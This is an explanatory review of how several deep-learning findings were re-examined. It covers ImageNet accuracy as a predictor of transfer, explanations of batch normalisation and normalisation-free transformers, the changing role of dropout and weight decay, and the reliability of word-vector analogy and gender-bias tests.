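*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) reports all three measurements for 16 convolutional networks on 12 datasets. The networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 80.8%. The datasets covered subjects such as food, birds, cars and textures, and each had between 2,040 and 75,750 training images.

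A gain of one point means more on an easy dataset than on a hard one, so the researchers converted each accuracy p to log odds:

```
log odds = log(p / (1 − p))
```

Raising accuracy from 98% to 99% halves the errors and adds 0.70 to the log odds, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04. On the log-odds scale, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the 12 datasets was 0.99 with frozen features and 0.96 with fine-tuning.

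### The paper's own warnings

The correlation of 0.99 holds for networks that Kornblith and colleagues trained themselves, all with the same settings. When they used the publicly available versions, the correlation for frozen features was low and not statistically significant. They traced this to four training choices, including the regularizers label smoothing and dropout. These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point but harmed the frozen features about as much as switching from the best architecture to the worst. The effect was much smaller after fine-tuning.

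Pretraining also helped only slightly on two datasets that require fine distinctions. The best network identified car models with 93.3% accuracy after fine-tuning and 92.7% when trained from scratch. For aircraft, the figures were 89.0% and 88.8%. ImageNet contains more pictures of cars than the car dataset does, but it sorts them into only 10 categories rather than 196, so a network can do well on ImageNet without learning to distinguish model years.

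Pretraining saved time even where it barely improved accuracy. Across the datasets, fine-tuning came close to its best result about 17 times as fast as training from scratch.

The accuracy of networks trained from scratch still correlated with ImageNet accuracy. The correlation was 0.86 on the larger datasets, but only 0.29, and not significant, on those with fewer than 10,000 images. Some of the benefit of a better ImageNet network therefore came from its architecture. Kornblith and colleagues concluded that ImageNet architectures work well across datasets but that ImageNet features are less general than people had thought.

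### Detectors and medical images

Object detection seemed to depend on pretraining more than most tasks. A detector must draw a box around each object and name it, and researchers commonly believed that detectors were hard to train from scratch. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) tested this on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with about seven labelled objects per picture. They took a standard detector and changed only two things, using a form of normalisation that works with small batches and training for longer.

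The detectors were scored by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and depends on both finding objects and placing the boxes well. With a typical 180,000 training steps, the pretrained detector scored 40.3 and the one trained from scratch scored 36.8. With 540,000 steps, they scored 41.1 and 41.3. Earlier comparisons had stopped training too early and had not counted the computation used for pretraining.

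The researchers then repeated the comparison with fewer training images:

| COCO training images | Pretrained on ImageNet | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

Tuning the settings for the detector trained from scratch on 1,000 images raised its score only to 5.4. Pretraining also gave clearly better results on PASCAL VOC, which has 15,000 training images but fewer objects per image. He and colleagues called ImageNet pretraining a "historical workaround" for a shortage of data or computing power, and expected it to remain useful for some time.

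Medical images differ more from ImageNet. ImageNet photographs usually have one obvious subject, while the signs of disease in a photograph of the back of the eye can be tiny red dots. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease from about 200,000 such photographs. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy one. Pretraining on ImageNet raised the AUC of ResNet-50 from 96.4% to 96.7%. A convolutional network about one twentieth the size reached 95.8% with or without pretraining, although it was far worse than ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Results on chest X-rays were mixed.

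With only 5,000 eye images, pretraining helped ResNet-50 more, raising its AUC from 92.2% to 94.6%. But a smaller network trained from scratch reached 93.6%, which means much of the benefit came from making up for ResNet-50 being too large for the data.

Raghu and colleagues also found that only the lowest layers reused ImageNet features much. When they gave a network random starting weights with the same scale as the pretrained ones, this alone made training much faster. The speed-up from pretraining is therefore partly *re-explained*, since some of it comes from the scale of the starting weights rather than from what the network learned about photographs.

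### Learning features without category labels

By 2020 researchers had good ways to pretrain an image network without any labels. One family, called contrastive learning, works as follows:

1. Take a batch of photographs and make two altered copies of each, for example by cropping them at random and changing their colours.
2. Have the network turn every copy into a list of numbers.
3. Measure the similarity of these lists.
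4. Adjust the weights to make the two copies of the same photograph more similar to each other and less similar to copies of other photographs.

A common loss for one copy is

```
loss = −log [ e^(s/τ) / (e^(s/τ) + sum of e^(r/τ)) ]
```

where s is its similarity to the other copy of the same photograph, each r is its similarity to a copy of a different photograph, and τ is a setting chosen in advance. Suppose τ is 0.5, s is 0.9 and there are three other pictures, each with a similarity of 0.1. The fraction is then 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. If s were also 0.1, the network could not tell the matching copy from the others. The fraction would be 1/4 and the loss 1.39. Comparing with other photographs also prevents the network from giving every picture the same list, which would make all the copies match perfectly.

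Masked pretraining cuts a picture into patches, hides most of them and trains the network to fill in the missing pixels. To fill in the hidden parts of a dog, the network has to learn something about what dogs look like.

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, learns from photographs and their captions. One network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each caption. Training makes a photograph's list similar to its own caption's list and dissimilar to the lists for other captions in the batch. The loss has the same form as before, with a caption in place of the second copy. Nobody has to sort the photographs into categories, because the captions are already on the web. CLIP can also classify photographs without further training, by checking whether a photograph's list is closer to the list for "a photo of a cat" or "a photo of a dog".

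### Self-supervised networks break the pattern

*How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales, 2020) compared 13 self-supervised networks with a supervised one on 40 tasks. All were ResNet-50s pretrained on the same ImageNet photographs. With frozen features, the best self-supervised network averaged 78.9% on 11 classification datasets, and the supervised network averaged 73.8%. Fine-tuning narrowed the average gap to about one point. Yet the supervised network scored higher on ImageNet itself, 77.2% to 75.2%.

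Among these networks, ImageNet accuracy still predicted accuracy on ordinary photographs well when labelled examples were plentiful. It was less reliable for object detection, and almost useless for segmentation, where the network assigns every pixel to a category. It did not predict accuracy on skin lesions at all. The network that did best at segmentation was consistently poor at classification.

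The supervised network kept an advantage in one setting, winning on eight of ten datasets of ordinary photographs when given 20 examples per category. The self-supervised networks also seemed to lose colour information, probably because their training had treated recoloured copies of a picture as equivalent. This could matter for tasks such as grading fruit. Ericsson and colleagues used downloaded networks that differed in training time and augmentation, so the ranking of individual methods is less certain than the overall pattern.

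In *Diverse Imagenet Models Transfer Better*, Nayman, Golbert and colleagues (2022) examined 40 networks trained with labels, with self-supervision, or with both. They found that including self-supervised networks significantly weakened the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and transfer. They suggested multiplying ImageNet accuracy by a measure of how varied a network's features are. In one version, this measure is the number of clusters of similar weight vectors divided by the total number of vectors. The product had a correlation of 0.88 with transfer after fine-tuning.

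Nayman and colleagues also tried to combine the strengths of both kinds of training. They trained a self-supervised network further with ImageNet labels, but updated the main network only once for every four updates of its last layer, so that it kept most of its varied features. When they started from a network trained with DINO, a self-supervised method, the result scored 77.5% on ImageNet, against 78.7% for ordinary supervised training. Its frozen features did better on birds (66.0% against 60.9%) but worse on dogs (86.9% against 90.4%), probably because ImageNet's categories include many dog breeds.

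The diversity measure is less well established than the weakened correlation. Nayman and colleagues point out that rescaling a network's weights can raise the measure without changing what the network does. For vision transformers, the usual fine-tuning with labels transferred best, so slowing the updates to preserve diversity did not help.

### Photographs from outside the web

All 12 datasets that Kornblith and colleagues used came from the web, as ImageNet did. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) chose six datasets collected for practical purposes. They fine-tuned 19 networks on each, from AlexNet to ConvNeXt, and tuned the training settings extensively. The table covers the networks with more than 70% ImageNet accuracy. The last column gives the average gain in task score, on a scale of 0 to 100, for each extra percentage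 point of ImageNet accuracy.

| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Gain per ImageNet point |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Animals in camera-trap pictures | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Melanoma | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Nearly every network scored above 98.5% on satellite images, so there was little left to gain. That explanation does not apply to eye disease, where scores still had room to improve. Fang and colleagues' version of a network called Inception-ResNet v2 scored 0.896 in an online competition, where 1 means perfect agreement with the doctors' grades. The winning team's version of the same network scored 0.927. Better training could therefore still improve the results, even though newer architectures did not.

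To check whether their method had caused the difference from the 2018 results, the researchers used the same set-up on CIFAR-10, one of the earlier datasets, and again found a strong correlation. CIFAR-10 has only ten categories, so having few categories does not seem to be the reason either. They think the source of the pictures matters most, though six datasets are not enough to establish this. The choice of score also affects the result, since on melanoma, plain accuracy followed ImageNet accuracy more closely than the AUC in the table did.

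Fang and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP models, which were trained on a much wider range of images. A large CLIP model beat all the ImageNet networks on four of the six tasks, and a version that accepts larger images beat them on all six. Some of this advantage came from size. When the researchers compared CLIP and ImageNet versions of the same architectures, CLIP's pretraining helped on the camera-trap, protein and cassava-leaf tasks but gave no clear benefit on the other three.

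How well ImageNet accuracy predicts transfer thus depends on the networks and the task. It predicts transfer well for networks trained with labels and similar settings, when the new task involves ordinary web photographs. The belief that labels produce the best features also held only in some cases. It held against earlier self-supervised methods, and in 2020 it still held for small numbers of ordinary photographs.

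Pretraining on more and broader data has held up better as a way to improve transfer. It helped CLIP on three very different tasks, and it had earlier produced large gains for the vision transformers pretrained on 300 million images. The size of the benefit still depends on the task. He and colleagues reported that pretraining on 3,000 times as many images as ImageNet improved detection on COCO by only about 1.5 points.

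### Do image models need captions?

Chatbots that accept pictures usually contain a separately pretrained image network, and for several years developers mostly chose CLIP or a close relative. Networks trained on images alone did worse at answering questions about pictures, especially charts and printed text. CLIP models had typically learned from billions of captioned web images, while the image-only networks had often used only ImageNet or similar collections. Many researchers thought the captions explained the gap, but the difference in training images could also have contributed.

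*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) removed this difference by training both kinds of network on the same 2 billion web images. The CLIP models also received the captions. The visual models used DINOv2, in which a student network receives one altered copy of an image and learns to match a teacher network's output for another. The teacher is a slowly changing average of earlier versions of the student. Fan and colleagues froze each trained network, connected it to the same language model and tested it on 16 sets of questions.

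CLIP's scores largely stopped improving above 3 billion weights, while the visual models kept improving up to 7 billion, the largest size tested, and had the higher average from 5 billion on. Training the 7-billion-weight visual models on 8 billion examples instead of 2 billion also closed their gap with CLIP on charts and printed text. Masked pretraining showed a similar improvement with size. Visual models trained only on ImageNet did worse on every measure and did not improve with size, so visual pretraining had done worse in the older comparisons because it was given too little data.

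Language still played a part in these results. The makers of the image collection had selected pictures partly by their captions, and the language model still learned from pictures paired with text after Fan and colleagues connected it. Smaller CLIP models also appeared to need less data. The researchers did not adjust their standard training recipes for each model size, so CLIP might have kept improving with better settings.

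Meta took visual pretraining further later in 2025 with *DINOv3*. Its training images came from public Instagram posts, according to *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark for ultrasound images. Long training had tended to degrade large models' features for individual image patches, which are needed for tasks such as segmentation. DINOv3's developers countered this with "Gram anchoring", which keeps the similarities between all pairs of patches close to those in a teacher network. They report that on various vision tasks, the frozen model clearly outperforms earlier models, whether or not those were trained with captions.

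That is a developer's claim about its own model, and the models in the comparison had learned from different data. It also concerns vision tasks more than answering questions, where Fan and colleagues found that the two approaches performed similarly. *UltraBench 2* tests four of the smaller DINOv3 models, because good results on everyday pictures do not guarantee good results on ultrasound. Developers may be able to use both pictures and captions, since Meta's researchers aligned DINOv3 with text after its visual training.

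## Why did explanations of normalization and habits of regularization change?

From 2015 on, nearly all the leading image networks contained normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through a network. Their developers also used regularisation, techniques that discourage a network from memorising its training examples. Almost every large model still uses normalisation, but most researchers have given up the original explanation of why it works. The explanation of regularisation held up, but developers of language models largely stopped using it to prevent memorisation. Recent experiments suggest they may need regularisation for this again.

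### What batch normalisation does

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced the technique at Google. A network in training processes its examples in small batches. For each unit, batch normalisation collects the values x that the unit produces across the batch and computes

```
x̂ = (x − mean) / √(variance + ε)
y = γ × x̂ + β
```

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β, which let it restore whatever scale and average it needs.

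Suppose a unit produces 3, 9, 11 and 17 for the four photographs in a batch. The mean is 10 and the variance is 25, so the normalised values are −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. If γ is 2 and β is 1, the unit passes on −1.8, 0.6, 1.4 and 3.8.

If the fourth value were 33 instead of 17, the first photograph's normalised value would be about −0.97 instead of −1.4. After training, the network uses fixed averages from the training data, so the other photographs no longer affect this value.

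Ioffe and Szegedy added batch normalisation to a leading ImageNet classifier and matched its original accuracy in one fourteenth of the training steps, largely because the network could be trained at much higher learning rates.

### Internal covariate shift

Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the speed-up to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", their term for the change in the distribution of a layer's inputs as the weights of earlier layers change at every step. They argued that each layer has to keep adapting to this shift, and that fixing the mean and variance of its inputs reduces it.

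Other researchers soon treated this as established. *Normalization Propagation* (2016), which proposed an alternative, credits Ioffe and Szegedy with identifying "an important problem". Lipton and Steinhardt, in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), quote a 2015 paper that already calls it "well known" that the shift makes deep networks hard to train.

Lipton and Steinhardt objected that the idea of internal covariate shift was too vague to be true or false. There are many ways to measure the difference between two distributions, and Ioffe and Szegedy had never chosen one. They had also borrowed the term "covariate shift" from statistics, where it has a narrower meaning, that the inputs change while the correct answer for each input stays the same.

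In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested the explanation by training three versions of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10: one without batch normalisation, one with it, and one with random noise added after each normalisation layer. The noise had a different mean and spread at every step, so the next layer's inputs were even less stable than in the plain network. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalisation, and much better than the plain one.

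The same amount of noise stopped the plain network from training at all, so unstable inputs can do harm. But batch normalisation evidently works without keeping them stable.

Santurkar and colleagues also tried a definition of shift closer to the original intuition. They calculated a layer's gradient, updated all the earlier layers, and calculated the gradient again. The difference measures how much the updates to earlier layers changed what this layer needs to learn. By this measure, networks with batch normalisation had about as much shift as plain networks, or more. In a 25-layer network without nonlinear functions, the plain version had almost no shift, while the two gradients were almost uncorrelated in the normalised version, yet the normalised version trained far better.

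The benefit of batch normalisation is therefore a clear case of a *re-explained* finding, although researchers still disagree about the new explanation.

### Smoothness and other explanations

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother, so that its slope changes less as the weights change. A gradient describes the slope only at the current weights, so a long step may overshoot if the slope soon changes. On a smoother loss, the gradient stays accurate over a longer step, and training can use a higher learning rate. When the researchers moved along the gradient, it changed far less in the normalised network, at times by a factor of nearly 100. They also proved that, under certain conditions, adding a batch normalisation layer makes the loss smoother.

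Other ways of rescaling the values, such as dividing by their average absolute size, had similar effects on smoothness and performance. These methods made the distributions of layer inputs shift more than in a plain network, which is further evidence against the original explanation.

*Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) accepts the evidence against internal covariate shift but offers another explanation in its place. It attributes the speed-up to separating the length of a unit's list of weights from its direction, so that training can adjust each independently. In the example with four photographs, doubling all the unit's weights would double its values to 6, 18, 22 and 34. The mean and the square root of the variance would also double, so the normalised values would stay the same.

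This also supports the idea that normalization tunes the learning rate automatically. If doubling the weights leaves the output unchanged, the slope at the doubled weights is half as steep. A step then moves the weights half as far, which is a quarter as far relative to their size. Units whose weights have grown large therefore learn more slowly.

These explanations are compatible. Santurkar and colleagues showed that normalized networks have a smoother loss and train faster, but smoothness may not explain all of the improvement.

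### Do transformers need normalisation?

Batch normalisation suits text poorly, because sentences vary in length and the averages can differ a lot between batches. Transformers instead use layer normalisation, which calculates the mean and variance across the features of a single token. If 3, 9, 11 and 17 were the four features of one token, the normalised values would again be −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4, but other tokens would have no effect on them.

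Many language models, including Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, use a simpler version called root-mean-square normalisation, or RMSNorm. It divides each feature by the square root of the average squared feature, without subtracting the mean. In the example, the divisor is about 11.2, which gives 0.27, 0.80, 0.98 and 1.52. Neither method fixes the distribution of a unit's values across different examples, so the original explanation of batch normalisation would not apply to them.

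For years almost everyone assumed that deep networks needed some kind of normalisation. Some convolutional networks did without it, such as NFNet, which matched vision transformers. *Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) then presented a simple replacement for normalisation in transformers.

They began by plotting the outputs of trained layer normalisation layers against their inputs. For any one token the plot is a straight line, since the layer only subtracts one number and divides by another. But tokens with widely spread features have a larger divisor and so a flatter line. In the deeper layers, all the lines together formed an S-shaped curve. About 99% of the points lay on its nearly straight middle part, while the layer squashed the few extreme values. Zhu and colleagues therefore replaced each normalisation layer with an S-shaped function called Dynamic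 Tanh, or DyT:

```
DyT(x) = γ × tanh(α × x) + β
```

The network learns α, and the function needs no averages. A medium-sized vision transformer with DyT scored 82.5% on ImageNet, against 82.3% with layer normalisation. Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters were also trained with DyT on 200 billion tokens, and their final training loss was within 0.01 of the loss with RMSNorm at every size. When the researchers removed the tanh from the vision transformer and kept only α, accuracy reached 61% before training failed.

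The belief that transformers need normalisation layers is thus *refuted*, at least for models like these. They still seem to need something that does part of the same job. During training, α stayed close to the inverse of the inputs' standard deviation, the factor by which a normalisation layer would have scaled them. The language models also needed carefully chosen starting values for α, and DyT worked poorly as a replacement for batch normalisation in older convolutional networks.

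In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested which properties such a function needs. They found that it should be roughly centred on zero, respond to small inputs, never reverse direction and not grow too fast. Training failed with a straight line, but the same line with its output capped at −1 and 1 scored 82.2% on ImageNet. Their best function scored 82.8%. It had a higher training loss than layer normalisation, so its advantage came from generalising better.

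Others have found DyT less dependable. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (Byun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as fragile in deep networks and restores some of the averages to stabilise it. *SeeDNorm* (2025) points out that DyT, unlike RMSNorm, cannot adjust the gradient's size to the input's.

The effect of DyT also depends on the amount of data. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026), replacing layer normalisation with DyT in a 64-million-parameter model lowered validation loss by 27% with 1 million training tokens but raised it by 19% with 118 million. With the smaller dataset, DyT worked as a regulariser because about half of its outputs were close to their limits, which left the model less capacity to memorise.

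### Why regularisation used to help

AlexNet went through its 1.2 million training photographs about 90 times. With that much repetition, a large network can keep lowering its training loss by memorising individual photographs.

Dropout makes memorising harder because it randomly switches off units at every training step. If each unit has a 0.5 probability of being switched off, ten units that together recognise one particular photograph will all be on in only about 1 step in 1,000. The network therefore does better if it learns features that are each useful without the others.

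Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

```
new w = w − η × (slope + λ × w)
```

where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, a weight loses 0.01% of its size per step. If the data never pushed it back up, it would fall to about 37% of its starting size after 10,000 steps. Patterns that recur in many examples keep renewing their weights, while the quirks of a single example have less chance to.

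Early stopping is simpler still. The developer checks the loss on a validation set during training and stops when that loss begins to rise, even if the training loss is still falling.

### A single pass over the data

Web text was so plentiful that developers of large language models usually ran out of computing power before they ran out of text. *No Train No Gain* (2023) notes that even the largest models typically trained on their data no more than once.

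When a model trains on its data in a single pass, every batch is new to it, apart from duplicates, so its loss on a batch before the weights change is a test on unseen text. Memorising a passage does little to reduce the loss if the passage never appears again. Validation loss usually doesn't rise either, so early stopping has little use. Dropout still has a drawback, because it switches off part of the network at every step.

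*One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) made an early case for training on each example only once. When data had to be repeated, it suggested using no dropout in the first pass and more in each later one. Dropout rates were already falling, from a usual 0.5 in 2012 to 0.1 in the language models BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019). Meta did not report using any dropout in Llama in 2023.

Developers had largely abandoned dropout before anyone tested the decision thoroughly. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, tested it on BERT and on two other language models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They compared no dropout with rates of up to 0.3, and also tried using dropout only in the first 35% of training. The models without dropout had a lower loss and scored better on grammar judgments and, after fine-tuning, on question answering. Higher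 dropout rates made the results worse. They did use dropout during fine-tuning, because they went through the question-answering data more than once.

The number of passes over the training data may also explain the failure of layer dropping, which skips layers at random to speed up training. Its inventors trained on the same text for 186 passes. *No Train No Gain* reports that the method prevented overfitting when data was repeated, which suggests that its original success came partly from regularisation.

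Weight decay remained in use, usually at 0.1, the strength OpenAI had used for GPT-3. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues argue in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023) that in nearly single-pass training, weight decay lowers the training loss and makes training more stable. If it worked by preventing memorisation, it would be expected to raise the training loss.

Normalisation is probably part of the new explanation for why weight decay is useful in language models. Weights that feed into a normalisation layer can grow without changing the output, but as they grow, each training step changes them proportionally less. Weight decay stops this growth, which keeps the weights learning at a useful speed. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) describes how this balances learning across the parts of a network.

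### What happens when data runs short

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) report in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power spent on pretraining grows about fourfold a year. If this continues, developers will have to train models on the same text many times. The researchers simulated this by training models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on computation.

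With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the models began to overfit after too many passes. Larger models were no solution, since one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million even at the best number of passes for each. The researchers then tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of passes:

| Parameters | Best weight decay | Best number of passes |
|---|---|---|
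| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 |

The best weight decay for the two largest models was 32 times the usual value. At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight that received no gradient from the data would shrink to 37% of its size in about 310 steps instead of 10,000. With these settings, every increase in model size lowered the validation loss, and Kim and colleagues estimated that the loss would approach 3.43 as models grew infinitely large.

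Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models worked even better, with an estimated limit of 3.27 for models of 300 million parameters. These models did best with more passes and less weight decay than a single model. Kim and colleagues suggest that overfitting may help here because each model picks up different aspects of the data.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the benefit of strong weight decay, which lowered the loss of a 257-million-parameter model trained on 100 million tokens from 3.88 to 3.42. This also undermined a newer claim that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden words, make better use of repeated data than ordinary ones. With a weight decay of 0.1, the diffusion model did have a lower loss, 3.60 against 3.88. With strong weight decay, the two were about equal, at 3.48 for the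 diffusion model and 3.42 for the ordinary one. The diffusion figure is only an upper bound, so the difference does not show that the diffusion model was worse. As with the LSTM, the older method had looked inferior because nobody had tuned it properly for the comparison.

Hiding words did help a little when Xu and colleagues added this to the training of an ordinary model that already used strong weight decay. At 1.4 billion parameters, it lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317.

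The value of heavy regularisation is the clearest example in deep learning's recent history of a finding that depends on training conditions. Heavy regularisation helped when networks trained on small datasets many times, stopped helping when they trained on huge datasets once, and helped again when researchers went back to repeating data. The reason is well understood. Memorising text reduces a model's training loss much more when the same text appears again later in training.

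Strong weight decay is only one way to regularise, however. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens and varied the number of text sequences in each batch. Small batches give noisier gradients, which seem to discourage memorisation. The best loss was 2.977 with 64 sequences per batch and 3.124 with 512. Tuning weight decay mattered for the large batches, but with 64 sequences the best value for the first pass, 0.3, remained best through all 20. Cutting the documents into new sequences for every pass also helped, lowering the large-batch loss to 3.064.

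When these three groups trained models from scratch on repeated text, they used at most 1.5 billion parameters and 3 billion different tokens, while developers train leading models on trillions of tokens. Small batches may also be impractical at that scale because they require so many sequential steps. Min extrapolates to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens and gets 214 passes and a training time of more than 22 years, a figure meant only as an illustration. A developer with a deadline would have to use larger batches, which needed careful tuning of weight decay in Min's experiments.

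## What is left of word-vector analogies and bias tests?

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers. Before transformers, researchers often trained such lists separately and published them for others to use. Two findings about these static word vectors, or word embeddings, became famous outside machine learning. Simple arithmetic on the vectors seemed to solve analogies and to expose social prejudice.

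### One vector for each word

A static word vector is a list of numbers, typically a few hundred, that stays the same wherever the word appears. Training adjusts the vectors so that they predict which words occur near each other in a large body of text. "Coffee" and "tea" both occur near "cup" and "drink", so they end up with similar vectors. Researchers usually measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if perpendicular.

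In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that the vectors also capture relations between words. If you take the vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the nearest word is supposed to be "queen". They released a training program called word2vec and a test of 19,544 such analogies in 14 categories, including capitals, currencies and plurals. Very different training methods produced the same structure, and *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations* (2015) called the reason a mystery.

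### What the analogy test measured

Suppose each vector had only two numbers:

```
king = (5, 1)     queen = (5, 2.5)
man  = (1, 1)     woman = (1, 1.4)

king − man + woman = (5, 1.4)
```

The result of "king" − "man" + "woman" is 0.4 away from "king" and 1.1 away from "queen", so the nearest word is "king". Measuring by angle gives the same answer. The usual code returns "queen" only because it excludes the three input words. The step from "man" to "woman" is 0.4 and the step from "king" to "queen" is 1.5, so the two pairs are not related in the same way, yet the analogy still passes the test.

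Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, found that real vectors behave much like this. When he allowed the input words as answers, the method returned the word in the "king" position 93% of the time and the word in the "woman" position 5% of the time.

He also tried leaving out the arithmetic. With the input words excluded, the standard method got 60% of the analogies right overall, while picking the nearest neighbour of "king", or of its counterpart in each analogy, got about 24%. For plurals, the nearest neighbour alone was right 70% of the time, because "bananas" is usually the closest word to "banana". Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still got 45% of the plurals right. Reversing the questions should make no difference if the pairs share an offset, but accuracy on US cities and their states fell from 69% to 17%. Part of that drop is expected,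 since a state has many cities and only one counts as correct.

*The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) likewise found that success depends on how similar the words' vectors already are. The choice of questions also affects scores. GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, scored 75% on earlier analogy tests but below 30% on a larger one (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*).

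The scores were therefore poor evidence that vectors encode relations as consistent offsets, and that reading of the scores is *refuted*. But the offsets carry some information. In Linzen's tests, the full method scored higher than the versions without the offset in every category, and by a wide margin for superlatives such as "bad" and "worst". *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) compared the vectors with people's judgments of which word pairs have similar relations, and found that the vectors captured some kinds of relation better than others.

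### The biased analogies

The best-known evidence of prejudice in word vectors was the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) repeated this query and similar ones on the widely used Google News vectors, with and without excluding the input words as possible answers.

| Query | Usual code | Input words allowed |
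|---|---|---|
| man : doctor, woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor, she : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer, woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

The usual code excludes the input words, so it could not have returned "doctor", which is arguably the unbiased answer. When input words are allowed, the method tends to return one of them whatever the question, and accuracy on Mikolov's test falls from 74% to 21%. The last column is therefore no evidence of fairness, and the analogies are very weak evidence about bias either way.

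Nissim and colleagues also showed how much the results depend on the researcher's choices. Someone who looks through a long list of answers for a prejudiced one will probably find it. Another search method, designed to find pairs of words with a similar offset, completed "man is to doctor as woman is to" with "doctors", "nurse", "midwife" or "gynecologist", depending on vocabulary size and a similarity threshold. Thomas Manzini and colleagues had reported the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police", but they had accidentally entered the query the wrong way round. Their vectors had actually produced "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They corrected the mistake in later versions of their paper.

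### Measuring and removing bias

A less arbitrary test came from Aylin Caliskan and colleagues in 2017. Their Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, imitates a psychological test of people's unconscious associations. It takes two sets of target words, such as career words and family words, and two sets of attribute words, such as male and female names. For each target word w it computes

```
s(w) = average cosine of w with the male names
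     − average cosine of w with the female names
```

If "salary" has an average cosine of 0.30 with the male names and 0.20 with the female ones, its score is 0.10. If "wedding" has 0.15 and 0.35, its score is −0.20. The test adds up the scores of the career words and subtracts those of the family words. It then shuffles the target words between the two sets many times to see how often chance gives a result at least as large. Caliskan and colleagues found that word vectors contain many of the same associations as people do. They also found that the vectors' gender associations for occupations correlated with the proportions of men and women in those jobs.

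Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues had already proposed a way to remove gender bias in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016). They estimated a gender direction g from the differences between pairs such as "he" and "she". They then removed each neutral word's component along it:

```
new w = w − (w · g) × g
```

Here g has length 1. Words such as "mother" and "king", which are gendered by definition, kept their gender component. Afterwards "nurse" was exactly as close to "he" as to "she", and the vectors still did well on standard tests.

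For example, let g be (1, 0), "nurse" (−0.4, 0.9), "receptionist" (−0.3, 0.8) and "captain" (0.4, −0.6). The formula sets each word's first number to 0, so none of the words leans toward either gender. But "nurse" and "receptionist" are still close together, and "captain" is still far from both.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found the same thing in real vectors. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender bias before the correction, half male and half female, and used a program to sort the corrected vectors into two groups by similarity. The groups matched the words' original gender 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the correction and about 50% for random sorting. A classifier they trained on 1,000 corrected vectors identified the original gender of 4,000 other words with 88.9% accuracy.

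Another method confines gender to one coordinate during training so that users can drop it. It did no better, since a classifier still recovered the words' original gender associations with 96.5% accuracy. A program that screens job applications could therefore still learn to prefer words associated with men, even if none of them is closer to "he" than to "she".

Both methods removed the gender direction. The claim that this removed the gender bias is *refuted*, since most of the bias remained in the similarities between supposedly neutral words. Bolukbasi and colleagues had mentioned this "indirect bias" in a longer version of their paper but had not measured how much of it was left.

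### Do bias scores predict behaviour?

From 2018 on, language models such as BERT gave a word a different vector in each sentence, so "bank" no longer had the same vector in a sentence about a river as in one about interest rates, and there was no single vector to test. In 2019 Chandler May and colleagues adapted WEAT by putting its words into simple sentences and comparing the sentences' vectors. According to *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), they found that such tests could depend on assumptions that do not hold for every model. Later researchers found that different bias scores can disagree, and that a model's score can change while its behaviour stays the same.

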